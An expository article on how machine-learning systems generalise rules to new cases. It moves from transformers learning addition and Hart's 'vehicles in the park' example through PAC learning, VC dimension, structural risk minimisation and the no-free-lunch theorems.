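# How learned systems generalise rules to new cases, and the limits of statistical learning theory

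## Rules, examples and new cases

In machine learning, generalisation is a system's ability to handle cases that were not among the examples it learned from. A spam filter is useful only if it sorts tomorrow's email correctly, and a program that learned addition from worked examples only if it can do sums it has not seen. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples a learner needs to generalise, how rich a set of functions it may choose from, and how the new cases must relate to the old ones.

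Philosophers and lawyers have a similar, older problem. A rule covers more cases than a teacher uses to explain it, and a person who has grasped the rule can apply it to cases the teacher never mentioned. Whether a system that learns only from examples can do the same depends a good deal on the kind of rule.

### Learning from examples

A learning system starts from a training sample, a finite set of examples that each consist of a case and its answer. For addition, one example might be the case "34 + 58" with the answer "92". The system is a mathematical function that takes a case and produces an answer, which depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters are usually random at the start, so the answers are no better than guesses.

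Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Suppose the system has to produce the last digit of 34 + 58 and assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct digit, 2. The loss is about 2.30 if that probability is 0.1, about 0.11 if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 1. The training program averages the loss over many examples, uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter to lower the average, and moves each one a little in that direction. Each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ is the average loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. The program repeats this step, often many thousands of times, without anyone writing the rule for addition into it.

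A low loss on the training sample proves little by itself, because a lookup table would do just as well. A table that stores "34 + 58 = 92" and every other training example gets them all right, but it has no entry for 35 + 58 if that sum wasn't in the sample. Storing every possible sum is impractical. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) puts the number of distinct five-digit additions at 10 billion, so a sample of a million covers one in ten thousand. Developers therefore hold some cases back from training and test the system on those. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), for instance, Cai, Lee and colleagues tested their networks on a fixed set of 1,024 examples and gave credit only for exact matches.

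The systems in this research are mostly neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The weights make up most of the network's parameters. A transformer is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the digits of a number. Its characteristic operation, attention, lets the computation at each position draw on other positions, in proportions that depend on their content. A large language model is a very large neural network, usually a transformer, trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers commonly train it further to follow instructions. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind.

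A transformer can learn to add without being a language model. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trains one to add two numbers of at most four digits, using sequences that contain only digits, a plus sign and an equals sign. The transformer writes the units digit of the answer first, which suits addition because carries move from right to left. Researchers like small networks of this sort because they control every training example, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial language model.

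### Addition, and vehicles in the park

Addition is a determinate rule, meaning that a procedure fixes the correct answer in every case. Children learn at school to work from right to left, adding each pair of digits and any carry, writing down the last digit of the result and carrying the rest. *Rational Transductors* (2026) classifies columns by their effect on the carry. A column whose digits sum to more than 9 creates a carry, one that sums to exactly 9 passes on any incoming carry, and one that sums to less than 9 stops it. The procedure does not depend on the length of the numbers, so knowing it is enough to add numbers of any size, as *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) notes.

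An easy new case is 2314 + 5142 = 7456, where no column carries. A hard one is 555555555 + 444444448. The units column creates a carry, and because the other eight columns each sum to exactly 9, the carry passes through all of them to give 1000000003. Changing the final 8 to a 4 removes the carry and changes every digit of the answer, which becomes 999999999. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, found that their small transformers, of two or three layers, made their errors on long cascades of this kind. The rules of addition determine the correct answer in these cases too, so the difficulty lay entirely with the networks. After such cases were added to the training data, most of the resulting models exceeded 99.999% accuracy on problems of 5 to 15 digits.

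The second example comes from law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule is open-textured, meaning that its words settle the clear cases but leave others open. A family car of a model launched this year is an easy new case. No park keeper has dealt with one before, but it is plainly a vehicle. Hart's own doubtful cases were bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses an ambulance as its hard case. This is a good choice because everybody knows what an ambulance is, and the doubt is about whether the rule keeps it out.

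A definition settles some cases but leaves others open. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, and the lexicographer Bryan Garner proposed that the prohibition should cover any "sizable wheeled conveyance". The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes them as including ambulances, golf carts, mopeds, motorcycles "and (perhaps) Segways", and excluding remote-controlled cars, baby carriages, tricycles "or perhaps even bicycles". A reader may object to banning ambulances if a jogger has a heart attack by the pond. The definition also leaves Segways and bicycles uncertain, and "sizable" itself needs interpreting.

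"Determinate" and "open-textured" are working labels, and calling a rule open-textured does not imply that most of its applications are doubtful. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart devised the example to counter the legal realists, who he thought had spent so long on difficult appeals that they underrated how often law is clear. Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted even the clear cases, and asked whether the rule would exclude a working military truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. The label also does not specify whether a hard case has a right answer that is difficult to find, or has none until somebody with authority decides.

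### Cases inside and outside the distribution

How well a learned system handles a new case depends partly on how the case relates to the training sample. This relation can be described using the idea of a distribution, which is the process that produces cases together with the probability it gives each one. Suppose a program generates sums for training by choosing a length between 1 and 16 digits at random and then filling in the digits at random. A 12-digit sum that never came up in training is still in-distribution, because the same program could have produced it. Nearly every 12-digit sum in a test will be new to the system in this way. A 30-digit sum is out-of-distribution, because the program would never produce one.

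Cai and colleagues studied length generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. Transformers trained only on additions of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. Networks trained on both these short additions and related tasks with up to 32 digits, such as subtraction or marking where a carry occurs, often managed additions well beyond 16 digits. Training on copying the first of two long numbers as the related task did not help, so exposure to long inputs alone does not explain the improvement. Results varied a good deal between runs that differed only in their random starting parameters.

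Results vary widely in other experiments. In *Rational Transductors*, a standard transformer trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits got no 100-digit sum right, though it was a tiny network used as a baseline for the paper's own competing design. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports that a model with 5 million parameters, trained on up to 40 digits, reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits, better than a model more than fifty times its size. In one comparison, the paper counts 30-digit additions as in-distribution and 90-digit ones as out-of-distribution. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) summarises several such studies, in which transformers given specially formatted data reached two to three times their training length with high but imperfect accuracy. "Out-of-distribution" describes where a case comes from. Networks are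 more likely to fail on such cases, but how badly they do depends on the network, the data and some luck.

Some kinds of case are also so rare in a distribution that they are effectively absent. With random digits, a column sums to exactly 9 with probability 0.1 and creates a carry with probability 0.45. The chance that a random nine-digit addition carries all the way from the units column to the top, as 555555555 + 444444448 does, is then $0.45 \times 0.1^8$, or about one in 220 million. A test set of 1,024 random sums will almost certainly contain none of these, so a network that gets every one of them wrong can still score 100%. It makes sense to count such cases as out-of-distribution too. Adding them to the training sample may not be enough to fix the problem. The older network in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* was trained on 20-digit numbers with long carries deliberately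 included, and it usually handled a carry of 20 steps but not one of 30.

The rule against vehicles in the park has to be applied to new kinds of case because the world changes. A system that had learned the rule from decisions made in 1958 would have no examples of electric scooters or delivery robots. Hart observed that judges face the same problem, because people keep inventing variants of familiar things that share some features with the standard case but lack others.

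### Being right, following the rule, and disputed answers

For addition, we can measure whether a system answers new cases correctly and, within limits, prove that it will. The classical theory assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training sample. Under that assumption, the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework addresses whether a function learned from a random sample will probably have a low error on further cases. The 30-digit sum is outside the training distribution. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, point out that the formal theories cover such out-of-distribution cases only to a minimal extent and that no guarantee is available for them in general.

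A system can also give every answer that a rule requires without following the rule. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) distinguishes behaviour that merely accords with a rule from behaviour that is guided by one. Newton's laws describe the planets' orbits concisely, but the planets have no representation of those laws. A motorist who stops at a red light is guided by a rule, since she stops because she knows the traffic regulations, and an explanation of her stopping has to mention that knowledge. The paper sets a fairly strict standard for guidance, requiring a representation of the rule that has a causal effect on behaviour. A procedure that is merely built in does not qualify. By that standard a pocket calculator adds without following the rule for addition, and some readers will take this as a reason to adopt a weaker standard.

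We cannot tell from correct sums alone which description fits a trained network. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers learning addition mastered the most significant digit first and the units last, the reverse of the school method, which starts at the units because carries begin there. This is only weak evidence about how the finished network adds, because the order in which a skill develops can differ from the way it works once complete. But it is a reason not to assume that a network with the right answers uses the school method. The method matters in practice because two networks can agree on every sum in a test and then disagree on the first sum that needs a carry across many digits, if only one of them has learned something like the general procedure.

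All of this assumes that there is a correct answer to compare with the system's. Addition always has one, and a computer can generate millions of labelled examples. For the park rule, people have to make the labels by deciding cases, and they may disagree for good reasons about the doubtful ones. Hart wrote that fact situations "do not await us neatly labeled", but a training sample needs those labels. Interpretive judgement is the work of deciding, for reasons, what a rule requires where its words do not settle the matter. Some judges already use language models in this work. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes how the American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Such questions have no answer key, so if a system trained on past decisions lets the ambulance into the park, nobody can score its answer as right or wrong without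 first taking a position on what the rule requires.

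## What statistical learning theory guarantees about new cases

Statistical learning theory deals with learners whose training examples all come with an answer, and it does not address disputes about those answers. It originated in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). Its basic version covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam.

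### Sample error and risk

A hypothetical park keeper decides what may enter the park. She records ten yes/no features of everything that arrives at the gate, such as whether it has wheels and whether it has a motor. A case is a list of the ten answers, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible cases. A learner receives some of her records, each pairing a case with her decision, and has to find a function that predicts her decision about the next arrival.

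The sample error of a function $h$ is the fraction of the training sample that it gets wrong. For a sample $S$ of $m$ examples, each a case $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$,

$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of examples with } h(x_i) \neq y_i}{m}.$$

The risk of $h$, written $L_D(h)$, is the probability that $h$ gets a new case wrong when the case comes from $D$, the distribution that produced the sample. Users care about the risk, but computing it requires knowing $D$, while computing the sample error requires only the sample. Both measures count an answer as either right or wrong, unlike the logarithmic loss that developers use in training.

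The theory places no restriction on the shape of $D$. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf contrast this with ordinary statistics, which usually assumes that the distribution belongs to a known family. The answers can be partly random, for example because people make mistakes when sorting emails into spam and non-spam, or because the recorded features do not determine the answer. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule that guesses sex from height alone will be wrong for at least 40% of people that tall. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible risk, gives the more probable answer in every case, but a learner cannot identify that answer without knowing $D$.

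The learner picks its function from a set of candidates called a hypothesis class, $H$. The simplest method, empirical risk minimisation, picks a function in $H$ with the lowest sample error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the example of predicting from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. One possible class consists of all the rectangles on a chart of colour against softness, each of which predicts that the papayas inside it are tasty. Somebody who chooses this class rules out every other shape before tasting any papayas. This restriction is a form of inductive bias, since it makes the learner choose some functions over others that would fit the sample equally well.

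Some restriction of this kind is necessary because a class that contains every function also contains the lookup table. The lookup table has zero sample error if the answers are consistent, so empirical risk minimisation may well return it. Training a neural network is a rough form of empirical risk minimisation that reduces a smoother loss in small steps and may not reach the best function in the class.

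### Probably approximately correct

Even with a sensible hypothesis class, the sample may be unrepresentative, as when someone happens to taste only bad papayas on an island where 70% are good. A representative sample will still miss some fine details of the distribution because it is finite. A guarantee must allow for both problems. The confidence parameter $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of drawing a misleading sample, and the accuracy parameter $\epsilon$ is the acceptable extra risk when the sample is not misleading.

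A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if there is a learning method $A$ such that, for every choice of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, all samples above a certain size satisfy

$$\Pr\left[\,L_D(A(S)) \le \min_{h \in H} L_D(h) + \epsilon\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

whatever the distribution $D$. In words, the method will probably return a function whose risk is close to the lowest in the class.

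This requirement is demanding because a single sample size has to work for every distribution, including very peculiar ones. It is also lenient, because the learner is only compared with the best function in $H$. If the best papaya rectangle is wrong 30% of the time and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, a learner that is wrong 32% of the time has succeeded. A stricter version requires the risk itself to be low, but it assumes that some function in $H$ has zero risk. Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning in 1984, also required the method to run in a reasonable time. The results below concern only the number of examples.

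### Why the law of large numbers is not enough

For a single function chosen in advance, the law of large numbers guarantees that the sample error approaches the risk as the sample grows, just as the proportion of heads in repeated fair coin tosses approaches one half. Test sets rely on this. Hoeffding's inequality implies that a network's error rate on 1,024 random test cases, the number Cai and colleagues used, will be within about 4.2 percentage points of its risk with a probability of at least 95%.

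A learner, however, searches through many functions and keeps one because it did well on the sample, so luck plays a much bigger role than it does when the function is chosen in advance. If 1,024 functions answer ten yes-or-no questions by coin toss, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Empirical risk minimisation would choose that function because it made no errors on the sample, yet it would get about half of all further questions wrong if coin tosses supplied those answers too. The law of large numbers applies to each function separately, so it does not by itself guarantee that the function the learner selects will do as well on new cases as it did on the sample.

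The learner needs a sample large enough that probably no bad function in the class, meaning one with risk above $\epsilon$, looks good on it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David calculate this size for a finite class, assuming that some function in $H$ has zero risk. Because that function makes no errors on the sample, empirical risk minimisation will also return a function with zero sample error. It can therefore return a bad function only if some bad function gets every example in the sample right.

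A bad function gets one random example right with a probability of at most $1 - \epsilon$. The examples are independent, so it gets all $m$ of them right with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\epsilon m}$. Write $|H|$ for the number of functions in the class. There are at most $|H|$ bad ones, and the probability that at least one of them survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

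$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

The size of the class matters only through its logarithm. Squaring the number of functions doubles the first term and leaves the second alone.

### Ten yes/no features

Suppose the park keeper's decisions follow a conjunction, meaning a rule that bans whatever meets every requirement on a list, such as "has wheels, has a motor and is not answering an emergency call". A conjunction can require a feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, so ten features give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules. One more, which contradicts itself and so bans nothing, makes 59,050. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is

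$$m \ge \frac{10.99 + 4.61}{0.05} \approx 312.$$

With 312 of the keeper's decisions, there is at least a 99% chance that every conjunction that fits them all has a risk of 5% or less. This is because a conjunction with a higher risk has at most one chance in about 9 million of fitting all 312 decisions, and there are fewer than 60,000 conjunctions. The learner can easily find one that fits by starting with all twenty possible requirements and crossing off each one that some banned arrival failed to meet. The 312 decisions cover less than a third of the 1,024 kinds of arrival, so unless most arrivals are of a few common kinds, the learner must be predicting decisions about kinds it has never seen.

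Now let $H$ contain every possible function. Each of the 1,024 cases can have either answer, so there are $2^{1024}$ functions, and the same formula gives a sample size of about 14,288. If all the cases are equally common, a random sample of that size will include every one with a probability above 99.9%, and a lookup table will then make no mistakes. The bound is correct, but it guarantees nothing about new cases, because the sample will almost certainly leave no case unseen.

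The saving came entirely from the decision to consider only conjunctions. Nothing in the calculation shows that the keeper's decisions really follow one.

### Uniform convergence

The keeper may be inconsistent, or her reasons may not fit on a list of requirements, and then every conjunction will have some risk. Excluding bad functions with a perfect record is no longer enough, because the winner may not have a perfect record. The learner needs the sample error to be a good guide to the risk for all the functions in the class at once. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, a large enough sample ensures with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution, that

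$$|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in H.$$

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, borrows the phrase "what you see is what you get" for this kind of guarantee.

Empirical risk minimisation is safe when the property holds. Let $\hat{h}$ be the function it returns and $h^*$ the best function in the class. The risk of $\hat{h}$ is at most its sample error plus $\epsilon$. Its sample error is no higher than that of $h^*$, which in turn is at most the risk of $h^*$ plus $\epsilon$. Together these give

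$$L_D(\hat{h}) \le L_D(h^*) + 2\epsilon.$$

This requires a larger sample. If Hoeffding's inequality replaces the survival argument, the bound for a finite class becomes $m \ge (\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/2\epsilon^2$. For the ten-feature conjunctions, the learner needs about 3,119 examples, ten times as many as before, to ensure with 99% probability that no conjunction's risk exceeds its sample error by more than 0.05. The number is larger because distinguishing an error rate of 20% from one of 25% takes more data than catching a function that is wrong 5% of the time when a single mistake is enough to eliminate it.

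### Shattering and the VC dimension

Counting the functions in a class does not work if the class is infinite. A rule that bans everything over a certain weight can set the limit at any weight, so there are infinitely many such rules, yet the class is simple. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis devised a measure of complexity that also works for infinite classes. A class shatters a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them "yes" or "no", some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if there is no largest set.

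Suppose a bicycle weighs 15 kg and a car weighs 1,500 kg. A weight limit can ban the car or admit it, so weight limits shatter the set that contains only the car. They do not shatter the pair, because no limit bans the bicycle while admitting the car. The same is true of any other pair, so weight limits have a VC dimension of 1. Rules that ban everything between a lower and an upper weight can produce all four combinations of banning and admitting the car and the bicycle. But if we add a 200 kg motorcycle, no such rule can ban the bicycle and the car while admitting the motorcycle. These rules cannot shatter any other set of three weights either, so this class has a VC dimension of 2.

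The ten-feature conjunctions shatter a set of ten cases, each of which lacks exactly one feature. A conjunction can match any pattern of answers by requiring just the features that the "no" cases lack. Their VC dimension is at most 15, because shattering 16 cases takes $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ functions and there are only 59,050 conjunctions. The class of all functions shatters the full set of 1,024 cases.

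VC dimension need not match how complicated a formula looks. Sterkenburg's example is the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have one adjustable number, $\alpha$, but an infinite VC dimension because they can oscillate fast enough to fit any pattern of answers on sets of any size. In a symposium on their book *Reliable Reasoning* (Abstracta, *Special Issue III*, 2009), Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni connect VC dimension with falsification. If a class shatters a set of cases, no answers to those cases could refute the claim that some rule in the class is perfect.

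The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory is that, for yes/no questions, a hypothesis class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Finite VC dimension is also necessary and sufficient for uniform convergence, and empirical risk minimisation can learn any class that some method can learn. Richness is a problem because a class that shatters a set much larger than the sample contains functions that agree on the sample but label the rest of the set in every possible way.

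There is also a quantitative version. Up to constant factors, the number of examples required is

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

so halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as much data, and a class with ten times the VC dimension takes roughly ten times as much.

Before the sample is drawn, these guarantees describe how a method will probably perform. As Sterkenburg stresses, they do not strictly imply anything about the particular function the method selects, except that a reliable method selected it. They must also hold for the worst distribution, so they can require far more data than a learner needs in practice. The statistician Glenn Shafer, in the same issue of Abstracta, objected that interesting bounds require "cosmic sample sizes" and so explain little about the success of support vector machines, a leading method at the time. The problem is greater for today's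 large neural networks, whose hypothesis classes are so rich that the classical bounds are usually useless.

### Structural risk minimisation

The risk of the function that a learner returns has two parts. The approximation error is the risk of the best function in the class, and the estimation error is the amount by which the learner falls short of it:

$$L_D(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} L_D(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{L_D(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in H} L_D(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

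A larger class of rules is more likely to contain a good one, but it also tends to increase the estimation error, because the learner may fail to find that rule. The bounds so far cover only the estimation error.

Structural risk minimisation, also due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, uses the sample to help with this trade-off. The developer arranges a sequence of classes $H_1, H_2, \ldots$, usually with each one inside the next, and gives each class a weight $w(n)$, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. These weights share out the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among the classes. The learner then chooses the function with the lowest total of sample error and penalty. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for a function in $H_n$ is

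$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H_n) + \ln(1/w(n)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

A function that belongs to several classes gets the lowest of their penalties.

To apply this to the park keeper's records, let $H_1$ be the conjunctions with at most two requirements, $H_2$ all the conjunctions and $H_3$ all the functions, each with a weight of one third, and let $\delta$ be 0.01. Because these classes are finite, we can calculate the penalties from the Hoeffding bound, which uses the logarithm of the number of functions in place of the VC dimension.

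| Class | Number of functions | Penalty with 1,000 examples | Penalty with 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most two requirements | 201 | 0.074 | 0.007 |
| All conjunctions | 59,050 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| All functions | $2^{1024}$ | 0.598 | 0.060 |

With 1,000 examples, a conjunction with three or more requirements has to make at least 18 fewer errors than the best short one to be chosen. A function that is not a conjunction cannot be chosen, because its sample error would have to be more than 50 percentage points lower than that of the best short rule, and some rule with a single requirement always gets at least half the sample right. With 100,000 examples, the required gap is only about 5 points, so such a function can be chosen if it fits the sample much better.

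The method also works for some classes with infinite VC dimension, such as polynomial curves of every degree, if the developer can divide the class into a sequence of smaller classes that each have finite VC dimension. The guarantee is weaker because the number of examples needed depends on how far along the sequence the best function lies, which nobody knows beforehand.

### A qualified case for simplicity

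Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. Structural risk minimisation seems to put it into practice, and some computer scientists have claimed that learning theory proves it. Sterkenburg defends a more modest version, that we have a reason to make the hypothesis class as simple as our knowledge of the problem allows. By the fundamental theorem, only classes with a finite VC dimension have the PAC guarantee, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to express what they already know as such a class. The guarantee is stronger when the VC dimension is lower.

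The argument is about classes of functions, so it does not show that a simple function is more likely to be right than a complicated one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978 that his own results linking simplicity with credibility would have been the same for any equally large set of hypotheses, however complicated its members. A class of three very complicated formulas has a low VC dimension, and if one of them fits a large sample well, the theory gives as good a guarantee as it would for three straight lines.

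The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the theory offers no guidance about which small class to choose. Sterkenburg accepts this, because the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that does well in every possible situation. In his view, the justification is relative to the assumptions someone brings to a problem, and those assumptions also limit how far to simplify. A class with just one function has a VC dimension of zero and the strongest possible guarantee, but a learner restricted to it can't learn anything from data.

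This advice may also no longer be of much use, since developers of neural networks rarely begin with a small class. A sequel, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization* (2025), therefore defends the kind of trade-off that structural risk minimisation makes during learning. The philosopher John Norton poses the main challenge, arguing that talk of simplicity merely stands in for background facts about a domain. If he is right, a preference for simple classes works only where the truth happens to lie in one of them, and using the theory to justify that preference would be circular.

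Sterkenburg replies that the preference is a good bet even for somebody who does not believe that the truth is simple, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. His example has 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best function is in the 25th class, structural risk minimisation has an error bound a little over half as large as that of empirical risk minimisation on the largest class. If the best function appears only in the 100th, the bound for structural risk minimisation is about 2% larger. He admits that this helps little if the bound for the largest class was already too weak to use, but the developer can at least tell from a high sample error or a choice from late in the sequence that the classes were badly chosen.

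This defence of the procedure seems sound, but it gives no reason to expect good luck, and the developer still decides which functions go into the early classes.

### Four assumptions

All these results rest on four assumptions, each of which can fail when a system has to learn a rule.

The developer must fix the hypothesis class, or the sequence of classes, before looking at the sample. After seeing the sample, anybody can define a class containing only a function that fits it perfectly. That class would have a VC dimension of zero, but the derivation counts the functions that might have misled the learner, and that count is meaningless if the sample determined the class. Sterkenburg notes that, in practice, developers of neural networks work largely by trial and error, and the inductive biases of their designs are poorly understood.

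The class must also be limited in richness, and a finite VC dimension may not limit it enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of all functions computable by a C++ program of at most $10^9$ bits (about 125 megabytes). This class is finite, so it is PAC learnable, but with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the finite-class bound gives a sample size of about 14 billion examples.

The guarantees require that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample and that success be measured by average error over that distribution. Doubts about the first condition are older than the theory. In 1703 Jacob Bernoulli told Leibniz that if the younger of two people had outlived the older in 1,000 recorded pairs and died first in 500, one could conclude that the younger was twice as likely to survive. Leibniz answered that new diseases appear, so past deaths set no limit on future ones. Shafer, who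 retells the exchange in Abstracta, adds that the data sets used to compare methods generally fail tests of the same-distribution assumption, so researchers shuffle the data first. He also thinks a method can cope with a change in the cases if the relation between features and answers stays stable. That is sometimes true, but the rules of addition never change, and many of the transformers in the previous section still failed on longer sums. Average error can also hide failures on rare cases. If ambulances make up 2% of arrivals at the park, a function can get every one of them wrong and still have a risk below 5%.

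Finally, every example must come with a correct answer. The theory allows for some noise, such as an occasional email in the wrong folder, but it defines risk by whatever answers the source supplies. If the keeper misunderstands the rule and always turns ambulances away, a function that admits them counts as wrong each time.

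## Why examples alone do not single out a rule

Every guarantee in statistical learning theory depends on a hypothesis class that somebody chose before looking at the sample. There are several arguments that examples alone cannot settle that choice. The no-free-lunch theorems and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue" concern what we may believe about cases we have not seen. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes an answer to a new case correct at all. These arguments are easy to confuse because each involves strange rules that fit all the examples so far, but a good reply to one may not answer another.

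### Five cases out of eight

Suppose the park keeper records only three yes/no features of each arrival, which gives eight possible cases. A learner has seen her decide five of them.

| Arrival | Wheels | Motor | Emergency call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | yes | yes | no | ban |
| Bicycle | yes | no | no | admit |
| Petrol-driven model boat | no | yes | no | admit |
| Jogger | no | no | no | admit |
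| Paramedic on foot | no | no | yes | admit |
| Ambulance | yes | yes | yes | not seen |
| Paramedic on a bicycle | yes | no | yes | not seen |
| Air ambulance on skids | no | yes | yes | not seen |

Even if her decisions depend only on these features and she never contradicts herself, each of the three unseen cases could go either way, so $2^3 = 8$ rules fit her records. Four ban the ambulance and four admit it, and the rules split evenly on each of the other two cases as well. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three cases right under one rule, two right under three rules, one right under another three, and none right under the last. Averaged over the eight rules, it gets half the cases right.

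The keeper's five decisions fit a rule that bans things with wheels and a motor, but they fit equally well a rule that bans cars and air ambulances and admits everything else. The first rule would ban the ambulance and the second would admit it. If we find the second rule less believable, our reasons come from outside the table.

*Understanding Machine Learning* proves a no-free-lunch theorem that extends this counting to random samples. Suppose a learning method for yes/no questions receives $m$ examples, where $m$ is less than half the number of possible cases. For any such method, there is a distribution on which some function has zero risk, but the method has at least a 1 in 7 chance of returning a function with risk 1/8 or more.

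The proof picks $2m$ of the possible cases, makes them equally likely and considers every way of labelling them. The learner sees at most $m$ of them, so at least half remain unseen. On each unseen case, half of the labellings that fit the sample make the learner's answer wrong. Its expected risk, averaged over all the labellings, is therefore at least $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$, and at least one labelling must be as bad for it as the average. For that labelling, let $p$ be the probability that the risk reaches 1/8. The risk can't exceed 1 when this happens and is below 1/8 when it doesn't, so

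$$\frac{1}{4} \le p + \frac{1-p}{8},$$

which gives $p \ge 1/7$.

Ten features give 1,024 possible cases, and the learner with 312 of the keeper's decisions had seen fewer than half of them, so the theorem applies to it. That learner had at least a 99% chance of a risk no higher than 5%. This is consistent with the theorem because the 99% figure holds only for keepers whose decisions follow a conjunction. For some other keeper, whose decisions are just as consistent, the same learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of a risk of 12.5% or more. A learner with a different hypothesis class could do perfectly well with that keeper. If the number of possible cases is infinite, every sample covers less than half of them, so the class of all functions is not PAC learnable.

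David Wolpert, who published some of the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, went further and concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) reject this conclusion in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every possible learning situation. For the park, this means assuming that the keeper tosses a coin for each new kind of arrival, and nobody can learn to predict coin tosses. The theorem therefore shows that all methods are equally good in a world where learning is impossible, which is little cause for concern. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert needed to justify the equal weighting and never did.

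They accept a weaker claim that needs no average, which is that any method working from data alone will fail in some situation where another method would succeed. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves many results of this kind about learners who try to predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found the basic construction decades earlier. It takes any prediction program and produces a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program is always wrong. The sequence is still computable, because a second program can run the first and reverse its output, and so predict every digit correctly. Belot also shows that any method eventually stops making mistakes on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many others.

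### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer the sceptical reading of these theorems by pointing out that many standard methods do not work from data alone. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, needs both a sample and a hypothesis class, which they call a model. It therefore makes sense to ask how well the method uses a given model, but not whether the method on its own suits the world.

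They compare it with a perverse method that returns the function with the most errors on the sample. Let both methods use the same finite class $H$ and $m$ examples. The expected risk of empirical risk minimisation is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |H|}{2m}}$$

of the lowest risk in the class, whatever the distribution. The expected risk of the perverse method is within the same distance of the highest. For the 59,050 ten-feature conjunctions and 1,000 of the keeper's decisions, that distance is about 0.074. This is a clear reason to prefer the ordinary method, and it doesn't depend on any general belief that the world is friendly to learning.

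The three-feature table shows what a model contributes. If the keeper's rule is a conjunction, only two rules fit her five decisions. One bans everything with wheels and a motor, and the other does the same except for vehicles answering an emergency call. Both admit the paramedic on a bicycle and the air ambulance, so the learner can justifiably predict those decisions. The two rules differ on the ambulance, so that decision remains as uncertain as before.

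This argument does not justify the belief that her rule is a conjunction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this, and add that the assumption of a single distribution needs its own justification. Defending the choice of conjunctions by pointing to other park rules requires another inference from past cases to a new one, which needs its own assumptions. This regress leads beyond machine learning to David Hume's problem of how experience can justify any expectation about what we have not observed.

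Hume thought that all such inferences rest on one principle, that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that each inference may need some assumption without all of them needing the same one. I can have grounds for thinking that park rules are usually short without having grounds for a claim about all of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find Sober's view closer to how people argue in science, but they don't claim that it stops the regress. They also admit that their separation of method and model is harder to apply to deep neural networks.

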